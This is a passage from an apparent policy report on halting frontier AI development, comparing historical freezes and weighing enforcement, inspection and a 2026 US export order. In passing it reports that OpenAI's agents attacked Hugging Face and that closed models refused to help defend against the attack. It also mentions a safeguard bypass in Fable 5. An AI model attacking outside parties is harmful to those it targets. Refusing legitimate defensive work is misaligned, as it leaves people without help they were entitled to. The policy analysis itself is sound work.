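Middle powers are less able to bring about a halt. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from its market. If a large group of rich countries did this, the companies could lose a great deal of revenue, but it would be a poor defence against a company that kept its best models in-house and used them to build better ones. If the group excluded only American companies, its citizens might turn to Chinese models instead. Middle powers could also withhold supplies, especially Taiwan, which makes most of the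 world's most advanced chips. But Taiwan would be taking an enormous risk, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

### "Denial of technology"

An AI race can also harm poorer states, but some of them suspect that safety rules will keep them poor. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Its foreign minister also said that keeping human judgement and control over AI was the top priority, so the objection was to unequal restrictions. Roytburg thinks the main target was American chip controls.

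China has won support with this complaint. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. It presented the organization to the developing world as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. If poorer states saw a halt as an American scheme to hold them back, China might gain allies by opposing it.

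How much a halt would deny poorer states depends on its design. Under the draft treaty, they could keep using existing open models and do small training runs without approval. A run at the legal limit would need approval and $31 million of chips, which most governments could afford. A state that has never trained a large model could advance a long way before it reached that limit.

A halt would deprive poorer countries of the better open models that richer countries might otherwise have released, and these matter most to people who can't build their own. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models and which OpenAI's agents attacked in the summer. He told the Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model to fight off the attack because closed American models had refused to help, owing to their safeguards. He thought the bigger risk was a few companies and countries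 controlling AI. A halt would leave countries that rely on open models with today's versions, while richer states could still use any private models the treaty exempted.

A supporter of a halt can answer that the race would leave poorer states much further behind. In Forethought's example of accelerating growth, a country that starts with half its rival's output falls to a sixth of its rival's output, and most poor countries start with far less than half. That forecast comes from a speculative model, but rich countries are already refusing to sell some states the best chips. A poorer government would have reason to ask for chips and access to the exempt models before agreeing to give up anything else.

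## What did earlier freezes do to the balance of power?

Pakistan's complaint about "denial of technology" resembles one the Soviet Union made about the atomic bomb in 1946. The United States was then the only country with the bomb and offered to give it up, but Soviet officials thought the terms would keep the Americans ahead. Government freezes on new battleships, hospitals and taxis also give some evidence of when a freeze protects whoever is already ahead.

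### The bomb that America offered to give up

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the American proposal for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. No state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

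The Soviets objected mainly that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Until then, other states would let the Authority take charge of their uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. American engineers would still know how to build a bomb afterwards, and Baruch thought another country might need several years to make one from scratch.

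Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed in a telegram the Soviet idea of a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American plan "one-sided" and accused its supporters of seeking a "position of monopoly" for one country. He thought no monopoly could last, but objected that under the plan the ban would have to wait until states had agreed on every detail of the controls.

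The Americans also had a good reason not to destroy their bombs first, because they would then have had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

Baruch's team didn't try very hard to reach a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that they preferred no agreement to a worse one, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades without a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated three to four years, according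 to a 1972 report to the U.S. Congress. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

Groves won arguments partly because few people could see the secret evidence he relied on. Outsiders have a similar problem judging how far ahead the AI companies' unreleased models are. A leader that overestimates its lead will see less reason to bargain it away.

Ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. Because the plan never took effect, it is evidence of what a trailing state will refuse but not much evidence of how a freeze affects the balance of power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux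 and colleagues, concludes that rivals can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

### Five navies at fixed sizes

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took effect and limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years. The treaty named the ships each navy could keep, and the three largest navies had to scrap the rest, including some still under construction.

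1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) reports that during the negotiations the Japanese delegation put the existing naval strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5. The treaty set the ratio at 100 to 100 to 60. By that estimate, the United States, which had proposed the ratio, gained on both its rivals without building anything.

But Congress had also approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and Britain, which had the largest fleet, expected to come third if the race went on. So it gave up a lead that it expected to lose anyway.

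Japan's share mattered because its navy calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war near home. American naval planners broadly agreed, so they held out for 60%. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because his country could not easily afford a race. He also saw that the treaty would make the American fleet smaller, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. In return he got a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, so that an American fleet crossing the ocean would arrive weaker. Japan could trade an unfavourable ratio for this protection because it took part in the negotiations.

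The countries then competed in the ships that the treaty didn't cap. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that over the next few years Britain began building warships with nearly double the total tonnage of those that the United States and Japan began between them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships and gave Japan 69.75% of American strength in these classes overall. In heavy cruisers, which admirals cared about most, Japan's share eventually fell back to little more than 60%.

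The ratio became a grievance in Japan. Hardline admirals campaigned against both treaties, and an assailant shot the prime minister who had pushed the second one through. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its government wanted a "common upper limit" for every navy instead of a ratio, according to the newspaper report *Full Security*. The American Secretary of State replied that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

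People have disagreed about who gained. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Dingman reports that many Japanese who had lived through the war concluded instead that Japan had prospered and grown in relative strength while the limits lasted.

The Japanese view seriously challenges the idea that a freeze always favours the leader. A fixed ratio of 60% seems to preserve the leader's advantage if the follower would otherwise have caught up. But Japan was competing against a much richer country, and might have fallen further behind in an open race. China might be in a similar position if it can't get enough advanced chips.

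### Five nuclear states, and one rule for poison gas

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defined a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, members gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

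China first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. India first tested one in 1974 and has never joined the treaty, nor have Pakistan and Israel. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The treaty has therefore prevented a good deal of proliferation, but it has preserved the inequality it started with, because the five still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

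A cut-off date also rewards anyone who hurries to meet it. If AI companies expected a halt to exempt existing models, they would have a strong reason to train the largest models they could before the halt began.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping others from getting the bomb. Most other countries had their own reasons to join, because they didn't want their neighbours to have the bomb and many relied on an ally's protection. Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal to copy the treaty's exchange by sharing the benefits of AI with states that regulate it and restricting essential supplies to those that don't take part.

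The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all its members alike from having chemical weapons and requires those that had them to destroy them under inspection. In 1947 Gromyko had cited older agreements against gas warfare to argue for banning the atomic bomb, but those agreements prohibited only the use of gas, so countries could keep their stocks. Under the convention, Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both missed the original deadline by years.

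The leaders lost their advantage in this case, but they could easily do without it. Gas is unreliable on a battlefield, and the two countries with by far the largest stocks also had thousands of nuclear warheads. Such agreements are also unusual. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that required verification, and the other one has collapsed.

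### Hospitals and taxis

Freezes in markets are easier to study, because they last for decades and courts enforce them. In 2010 Congress used the Affordable Care Act to stop Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, from paying new hospitals owned by doctors. Critics had argued that the owners sent patients to their own hospitals and chose the healthiest and most profitable patients. Medicare provides half of all revenue at many hospitals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obamacare wounds doctor-owned hospitals*, so the rule worked as a ban on new doctor-owned hospitals. Existing ones kept their payments but could hardly expand.

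After years of growth, the number of physician-owned hospitals levelled off at about 230 to 250, according to The Daily Economy's *The Quiet Ban on Physician-Owned Hospitals*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study finds ACA blocked formation of physician-owned hospitals* reports that research in *Health Affairs* also found that the Affordable Care Act had effectively stopped new ones from forming. The national count only compares the years before and after the law, without a similar group of hospitals that the law didn't affect, but it is hard to think of another reason for growth to stop so suddenly.

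The law allows exceptions for expansion, but the Paragon Health Institute points out that only eight hospitals have formally requested one in sixteen years. It also cites the industry's trade group, an interested party, which counts 37 planned hospitals that were never built.

Ordinary hospitals gained more than the exempt doctor-owned hospitals, because they could still grow and the exempt ones couldn't. They also had one fewer kind of competitor. Their associations had lobbied for the restriction, according to the Mercatus Center, although the government's own reports on doctor-owned hospitals had been mixed. Rigney argues in *Reconsidering the ACA's ban on physician-owned hospitals* that the restriction mainly protected these established hospital systems at patients' expense.

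Hospital associations still defend the law. A 2025 bill would allow new doctor-owned hospitals in rural areas more than a 35-mile drive from an existing hospital, and would let all existing doctor-owned hospitals expand. The American Hospital Association's *Introduction of Physician-Owned Hospitals (POHs) Could Lead to Reduced Overall and Medicare* (2025) warns that this could reduce the profit margins of rural community hospitals. Lower margins might endanger patients there, but one would also expect a protected industry to make this argument.

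A halt to frontier AI could have a similar side effect. Companies that depend on selling ever better models would lose the most, while cloud providers, chipmakers and sellers of narrower software could keep growing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could end up more powerful than the AI companies the halt was meant to restrain.

Certificate-of-need laws are a looser kind of freeze. They require anyone who wants to open or enlarge a hospital to persuade state officials that the community needs it, and in many states existing hospitals can object. New York passed the first in 1964. Congress passed a law in 1974 that pushed the other states to follow, and repealed it in 1987. Some states then dropped their certificate-of-need laws and others kept them, so researchers can compare the two groups.

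Stratmann and Koopman (2016) found about 30% fewer hospitals per person in states with certificate-of-need laws, which require state approval to open or expand a hospital. These states may also differ from others in ways that affect the number of hospitals. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) studied heart surgery in Pennsylvania, which ended its law in 1996. More hospitals began offering the surgery and more patients went to better surgeons, but the costs of entry roughly cancelled out the benefits. Both studies indicate that such laws keep competitors out, but the second casts doubt on how much the public loses.

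New York's taxi licences show how valuable an exemption from a freeze can be. In 1937 the city stopped issuing new licences and let existing owners keep theirs. The licences, called medallions, could be sold, and by 2014 one cost more than $1 million. The buyer was paying only for permission to run a taxi, which the cap denied to anyone without a medallion.

Uber began operating in the city in 2011, using cars covered by separate rules that had no cap. By 2018 cars working for Uber and similar companies far outnumbered taxis, some medallions sold for less than $200,000, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one were ruined. The city then stopped issuing most new licences for cars under those rules too, again letting existing owners keep theirs. The original freeze had protected medallion owners for more than 70 years, until Uber and similar companies offered a substitute it didn't cover.

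### When compliance costs favour large companies

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is useful evidence on whether expensive rules help large companies, as critics of AI regulation often claim, although it didn't freeze anything. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023, *Privacy and Market Concentration*) recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used, for instance to show advertisements or measure their audiences, before and after enforcement began on 25 May 2018. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of suppliers for visitors in the EU fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers than the small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

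In slides on the project, Johnson and colleagues suggest two reasons. Large suppliers have more resources for complying with the law, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. Google and Facebook gained the most share, but AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* stresses that the effect was short-lived. Overall supplier numbers and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the change persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

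The study compares the same websites over time, so anything else that changed in those weeks could have affected the result. Even if the result is taken at face value, it suggests that compliance costs helped the largest companies for months, whereas the hospital and taxi freezes kept competitors out for years. If so, people who worry about lock-in should worry less about paperwork for AI companies than about a legal limit that followers can't exceed.

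### Which features protected the leaders

Several features of these freezes seem to have affected who gained from them. The table leaves out the GDPR, which did not limit entry.

| Freeze | Did leaders keep what they had? | Could latecomers reach the same level? | End date | Did those held back have a say? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Until controls worked | Yes, at zero | None | Yes, and the Soviet Union blocked it | Nobody, as it never took effect |
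| Washington Naval Treaty | Mostly | No | End of 1936 at the earliest | Yes | The United States, and perhaps Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | No | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Partly | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Yes, at zero | None | Yes | No possessor |
| Doctor-owned hospitals | Yes, but could hardly grow | No | None | Very little | Ordinary hospitals |
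| Certificate-of-need laws | Yes | Only with approval | Some states repealed them | Little | Established hospitals |
| Taxi medallions | Yes | Only by buying one | None | Little | Medallion owners, until Uber |

The clearest pattern is that leaders gained when they kept what they had and latecomers couldn't reach the same level. An end date by itself seems to matter less. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date and didn't entrench any country's lead, while the end of the Washington Naval Treaty freed Japan from its lower warship ratio but also restarted the naval arms race. Having a say in the rules helped Japan win a concession on island bases, but not equality, and helped the Soviet Union only to block a plan it disliked.

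The naval treaty and the taxi cap suggest that the effect of a freeze also depends on whether it covers substitutes. When it doesn't, competition moves to the substitutes, and the leaders may lose their advantage, as the medallion owners did. Under an AI halt, this could weaken lock-in, but it could also weaken the halt if developers found a route to powerful AI that the limits missed.

These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. The five nuclear states got their exemption because nobody could have taken their bombs away, so the exemption may have been more a result of their power than a source of it. The leading AI states and companies would probably have similar bargaining power over the terms of a halt.

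By these tests, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues looks more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it exempts existing models, holds latecomers below them and gives the United States and China the deciding votes. A ban on superintelligence like the one Sanders and Casar propose is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because nobody has superintelligence yet, so everyone would face the same limit. The leaders would also find such a ban easier to accept than a rule that made them destroy models they already sell.

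### Where AI differs

A convention that required leading AI companies to destroy their best models would be hard to verify, because a company could delete a model and secretly keep a copy. Destroying a battleship or a warhead is easier to verify, since rivals or inspectors can watch it happen. The convention would also favour whoever was willing to cheat. Inspectors might do better to control the chips needed to run the copies.

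Copying also helps those who are behind. A country that obtained a copy of a leading model could run it almost at once if it had enough chips, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had years of industrial work to do. Hatz cites Toby Ord's argument that even security like that at Los Alamos, the secret wartime bomb laboratory, would not keep key AI ideas from leaking to rival teams. Lock-in may therefore be weaker in AI than it was in nuclear weapons if leaders publish their models or the models leak.

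An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls the nuclear analogy weak because tens of firms and countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to stop. It recommends norms for responsible behaviour instead of trying to tightly restrict the technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, also think the comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These objections are strongest against attempts to control AI in general. A halt would apply only to the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford, although falling costs would gradually widen that group.

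AI also has many uses outside war. Few businesses lost anything when governments gave up poison gas, but companies and hospitals would lose a lot if they had to give up better AI, so both leaders and followers would have more reason to resist a halt. A ratio would also be harder to agree on, because computation is a poorer guide to a model's abilities than tonnage was to a battleship's power.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how a lead grows. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and still could not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. Having the bomb did not help the Americans build the next one ten times faster. If AI does speed up its own development that much, a lead of a few months might become too large for rivals to close, and they might never reach the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux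 thinks made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. States would then have to agree on a halt while one of them was still ahead, which Baruch and Gromyko failed to do.

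## Who would enforce a halt, and could the enforcer become the dominant power?

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the Baruch Plan, which would have had one international authority own or manage all the world's dangerous atomic work. But the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their data centres. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and an Executive Council would govern the agreement. The council would start with two members, the United States and China. Other states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small because a small group can change the rules faster.

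### What the inspectors would do

The inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues don't think governments could rely on owners to come forward, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore trace sales, look for sites that use suspicious amounts of electricity, demand access to those sites and encourage whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, since only a few factories make them.

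Inspectors would then have to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices inside the chips that can report this, inspectors would need continuous physical access to data centres. They would also compare medium-sized training runs with a list of approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

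AI research is harder to detect than a data centre, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still police it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers among them and gather intelligence on their work.

Punishments would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, treaty members could "disrupt" the forbidden project, which might mean sabotage or worse. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing chips, so a state that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run quickly, and the enforcers would have to be ready to act fast. Destroying the chips might give everyone else a decade or more of warning, but it would take away the safe uses of AI that the treaty is supposed to preserve.

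### A limit that shrinks every year

The draft treaty allows 16 undeclared H100s, which is fairly safe as long as 16 chips can't do much. The table shows what happens to this allowance if training methods keep tripling in efficiency each year.

| Years into the halt | What 16 H100s could do, in chips at the start | Chips needed to match 16 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 48 | 5.3 |
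| 2 | 144 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 432 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3,888 | 0.07 |

After three years, a single chip could do more than 16 could at the start. After five, a fifteenth of a chip, about what a gaming computer has, would be enough to match the original 16. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit accordingly. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that trying would be "not morally desirable". They would restrict research partly to avoid the need for such monitoring.

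Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, considers the same problem in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. If a leader stopped and the trend continued, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects a halt to slow the trend, since fewer people would be doing research, with fewer chips for experiments, but AI that can do research might speed it up again.

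Such AI would also make tracking human researchers much less useful. Inspectors would have to find out what people were asking existing models to do, which would mean reading ordinary users' conversations. Some companies already monitor these for other reasons. Anthropic kept customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to catch people bypassing its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A government enforcing a halt might want to read that data too.

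### Would a long halt need a world police state?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He compared the problem to tax havens, which persist because they profit from undercutting other countries' taxes, even though most governments would like to stop them. He thought a country that broke a halt might gain far more, perhaps growing richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concluded that a long halt would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

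This government would also have to watch individuals. Barnett expected that people would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform in about 30 years. That much computation cost around $1 million when he wrote. The draft treaty's ceiling is also 10²⁴ FLOP, so if he is right, people could eventually train human-level AI without exceeding it, unless the council lowered it.

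Making chips scarce would only delay this. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so Barnett calculated that a ban that raised the cost of making chips by 1,000% might delay it by only a decade. He thought that better algorithms came mostly from small experiments and published ideas, and that stopping them would mean policing what people consider free speech. He also worried that the damage would outlast the halt, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after communism ended.

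One reply is that AI development is much easier to see than tax avoidance. Frontier training runs take place in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Governments could monitor these companies and the largest data centres, and most people would never meet an inspector. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that, for at least a few years and possibly a good deal longer, this would keep anyone from building AI that could end the world.

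This reply is convincing for a halt of a few years, but it gets weaker as the computation needed falls. Carlsmith himself thinks algorithmic progress could be fatal to a halt lasting decades. He writes that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". Barnett was also writing about decades, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

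Barnett and Carlsmith seem to disagree about how much algorithmic research depends on large computers. If Barnett is right that small experiments drive this research, monitoring large computing sites won't stop it. Carlsmith thinks current research needs a lot of computing power for experiments, and if so, limiting chips would slow algorithmic progress too. Eth and Davidson counted experiments among the main bottlenecks in AI research, which supports Carlsmith, but nobody has tested what researchers would achieve if they had only small computers and a strong reason to use them well.

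Scher and colleagues expect that their halt might have to last decades, so Barnett's objection applies more strongly to their plan than to a five-year pause. They concede that an authoritarian government could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it might give permanent control to a handful of people. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that a state can have such powers without becoming a police state, but none of them covers a field as commercially important as AI.

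### When the inspector is also a competitor

Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI, but his main worry about them is that they could concentrate power. He worries less about regulation inside one country, because a regulator doesn't have to own what it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies can compete to make them.

Rival states have no neutral body to enforce a halt. An international regulator might need to see a project's secrets to judge whether it was safe, and Washington would assume that any Chinese staff were passing them to Beijing. States could avoid this problem by merging their AI work into a single project, but the regulator would then also control the most powerful AI in the world. Alternatively, one country could gain overwhelming military superiority, perhaps by using AI, and force everyone else to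 stop, but it would then already be the dominant power that the halt was supposed to prevent. Carlsmith fears such dominance even if the enforcer is a democracy.

He also thinks a halt could spread power out, because it would give institutions time to adapt and might stop one state from rushing to gain military supremacy. He finds it "quite unobvious" whether some kinds of restraint would reduce or worsen concentration of power.

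The draft treaty avoids both of the arrangements Carlsmith fears most, at least while the halt lasts. Nobody trains above the ceiling, and the United States and China each verify what the other is doing. This protects each of them well against domination by the other, but does little to protect anyone else. If the council accused a Brazilian company of breaking the rules, the company would face the two states with the strongest AI, which would also decide what the rules meant. Even if those states disagreed about most things, they might agree that no third country should catch up.

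Enforcement could also start a war. Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or physical strikes may be necessary to keep states from abandoning an agreement. He suggests states might deliberately build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. That could reassure rivals of similar strength, but a weaker state would expose its data centres to stronger states that it could not threaten in return.

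### Eighteen days in June

No international body has ever enforced a halt, but the US government has shown how quickly it can get a model switched off. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which told agencies to create a voluntary scheme for checking new models before release and ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

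Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw could help someone make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

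The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another meant to keep sensitive items from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide, but it had used the same kind of private letter, which binds one company immediately, to block sales of advanced chips to China.

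It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Between 2009 and 2014 the department published three opinions stating that remote access to software generally did not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the law didn't already cover it. The government could argue that foreigners can distil a model by questioning it, so access gives them the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, in a similar case, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

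Few people could review the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it and were not required to. The U.S. Code also exempts most decisions under the export law from the ordinary rules on public notice and judicial review. A company can still argue that the government has exceeded its authority. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did so in a federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the order was legal.

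The government loosened the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. DW reported that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

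For a few days, a handful of officials had a say in who could use the strongest new models from two leading companies. They used this power to protect infrastructure, and gave access to many organisations rather than to one loyal group. But the government chose its partners in private, and it had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation, but this is hard to confirm or rule out because the letter was secret and gave no specific reasons.

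The episode also shows that the government still faced considerable limits. Anthropic disputed the order in public the same day, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and members of both parties questioned Kessler. The government also had its own reason to settle, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI companies. That reason would be weaker during a halt, when the government would want companies to stop. The order also restricted only who could use two models, which is much easier than checking that nobody is training a new one.

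The government has kept the threat of enforcement. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the administration still hadn't published the scheme's framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

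### Could anyone check the enforcer?

The draft treaty relies mainly on shared control, and the June order shows why that would be useful. If the order had needed a foreign government's agreement, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its evidence to somebody outside the administration. But sharing control slows decisions, and a country suspected of cheating might vote to protect itself, which is why Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in such cases. A larger council would give middle powers some protection from a deal between Washington and Beijing, but each new member would make it slower and add another government that might leak secrets.

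Courts would be a better check on a national enforcer if Congress made the government prove its case. Rasser wants such a law, with an independent agency to review the security of AI models. The agency could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review, but would have to publish written findings within 30 days. The order would lapse without an independently validated finding, and courts could review any order that remained in force. The June order lasted 18 days, so it might have ended before the written findings were due, but it would have needed some validation at the start. The agency could also have chosen a milder remedy, such as a software fix with extra monitoring.

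Deadlines work better for an order against one model than for a general halt. If a halt lapsed whenever inspectors missed a deadline, a company could end it by delaying the inspections. A better design would keep the general limit in force and put the deadlines on particular actions, such as seizing chips or closing a laboratory.

Published decisions would let outsiders see whether officials treated companies alike. Officials would sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a flaw could help attackers exploit it. Rasser suggests both classified and public risk assessments. Outsiders reading the public version would still have to trust officials about the most important facts, as American politicians once trusted General Groves's estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. A few judges or legislators would therefore need to see the classified version too.

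It also matters who does the technical work. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, citing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rasser says the centre has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. A body that small would struggle to check the government's claims, let alone the companies'. Rasser wants Congress to protect its budget and give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, so that no president could replace them all at once. Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies and using sunset clauses, which make powers expire unless renewed.

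The hardest thing to limit is what inspectors learn. They would know where a country keeps its chips, which of its people can build advanced AI and perhaps how its companies train their models. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. A treaty could forbid members to use inspection data for anything except enforcing the halt, but compliance is hard to check, and a government would still know where its rival's data centres are. Collecting less information is safer. If a chip could prove that it was not training a model, and reveal nothing else, inspectors wouldn't have to look inside the data centre, but engineers haven't yet built one that rivals would trust.

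Most of these checks would also work far better in the United States than in China, where courts don't overrule the leadership. American inspectors might find a hidden data centre in China, but they would be much less likely to notice, or have any right to object, if the Chinese government used its new list of AI researchers to monitor its critics.

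## Who would decide when development resumes, and who would gain?

A mistake about when to end a halt is much harder to correct than a mistaken order by inspectors to close a laboratory, which a court or a later government can reverse. Suppose one company used the first months after a halt to build a far stronger model than anyone else had. Governments could bring the ceiling back, but if they exempted existing models again, they would protect that company's lead.

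People who can end a halt also have power while it lasts. A state whose consent is needed can ask for chips or trade concessions before it agrees. A company that learns the restart date early can order chips and hire researchers before its rivals do. Scher and colleagues expect that their treaty might postpone superintelligence for decades, and throughout that time a few officials would control something many others want.

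Finke notes that researchers have paid little attention to how a halt would end, because they naturally worked on the restrictions first. Finke's 2026 paper tries to address this.

### How other treaties end

Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which would raise the limit on training, from termination conditions, which would end the agreement for good. The paper assumes that governments would raise the limit gradually.

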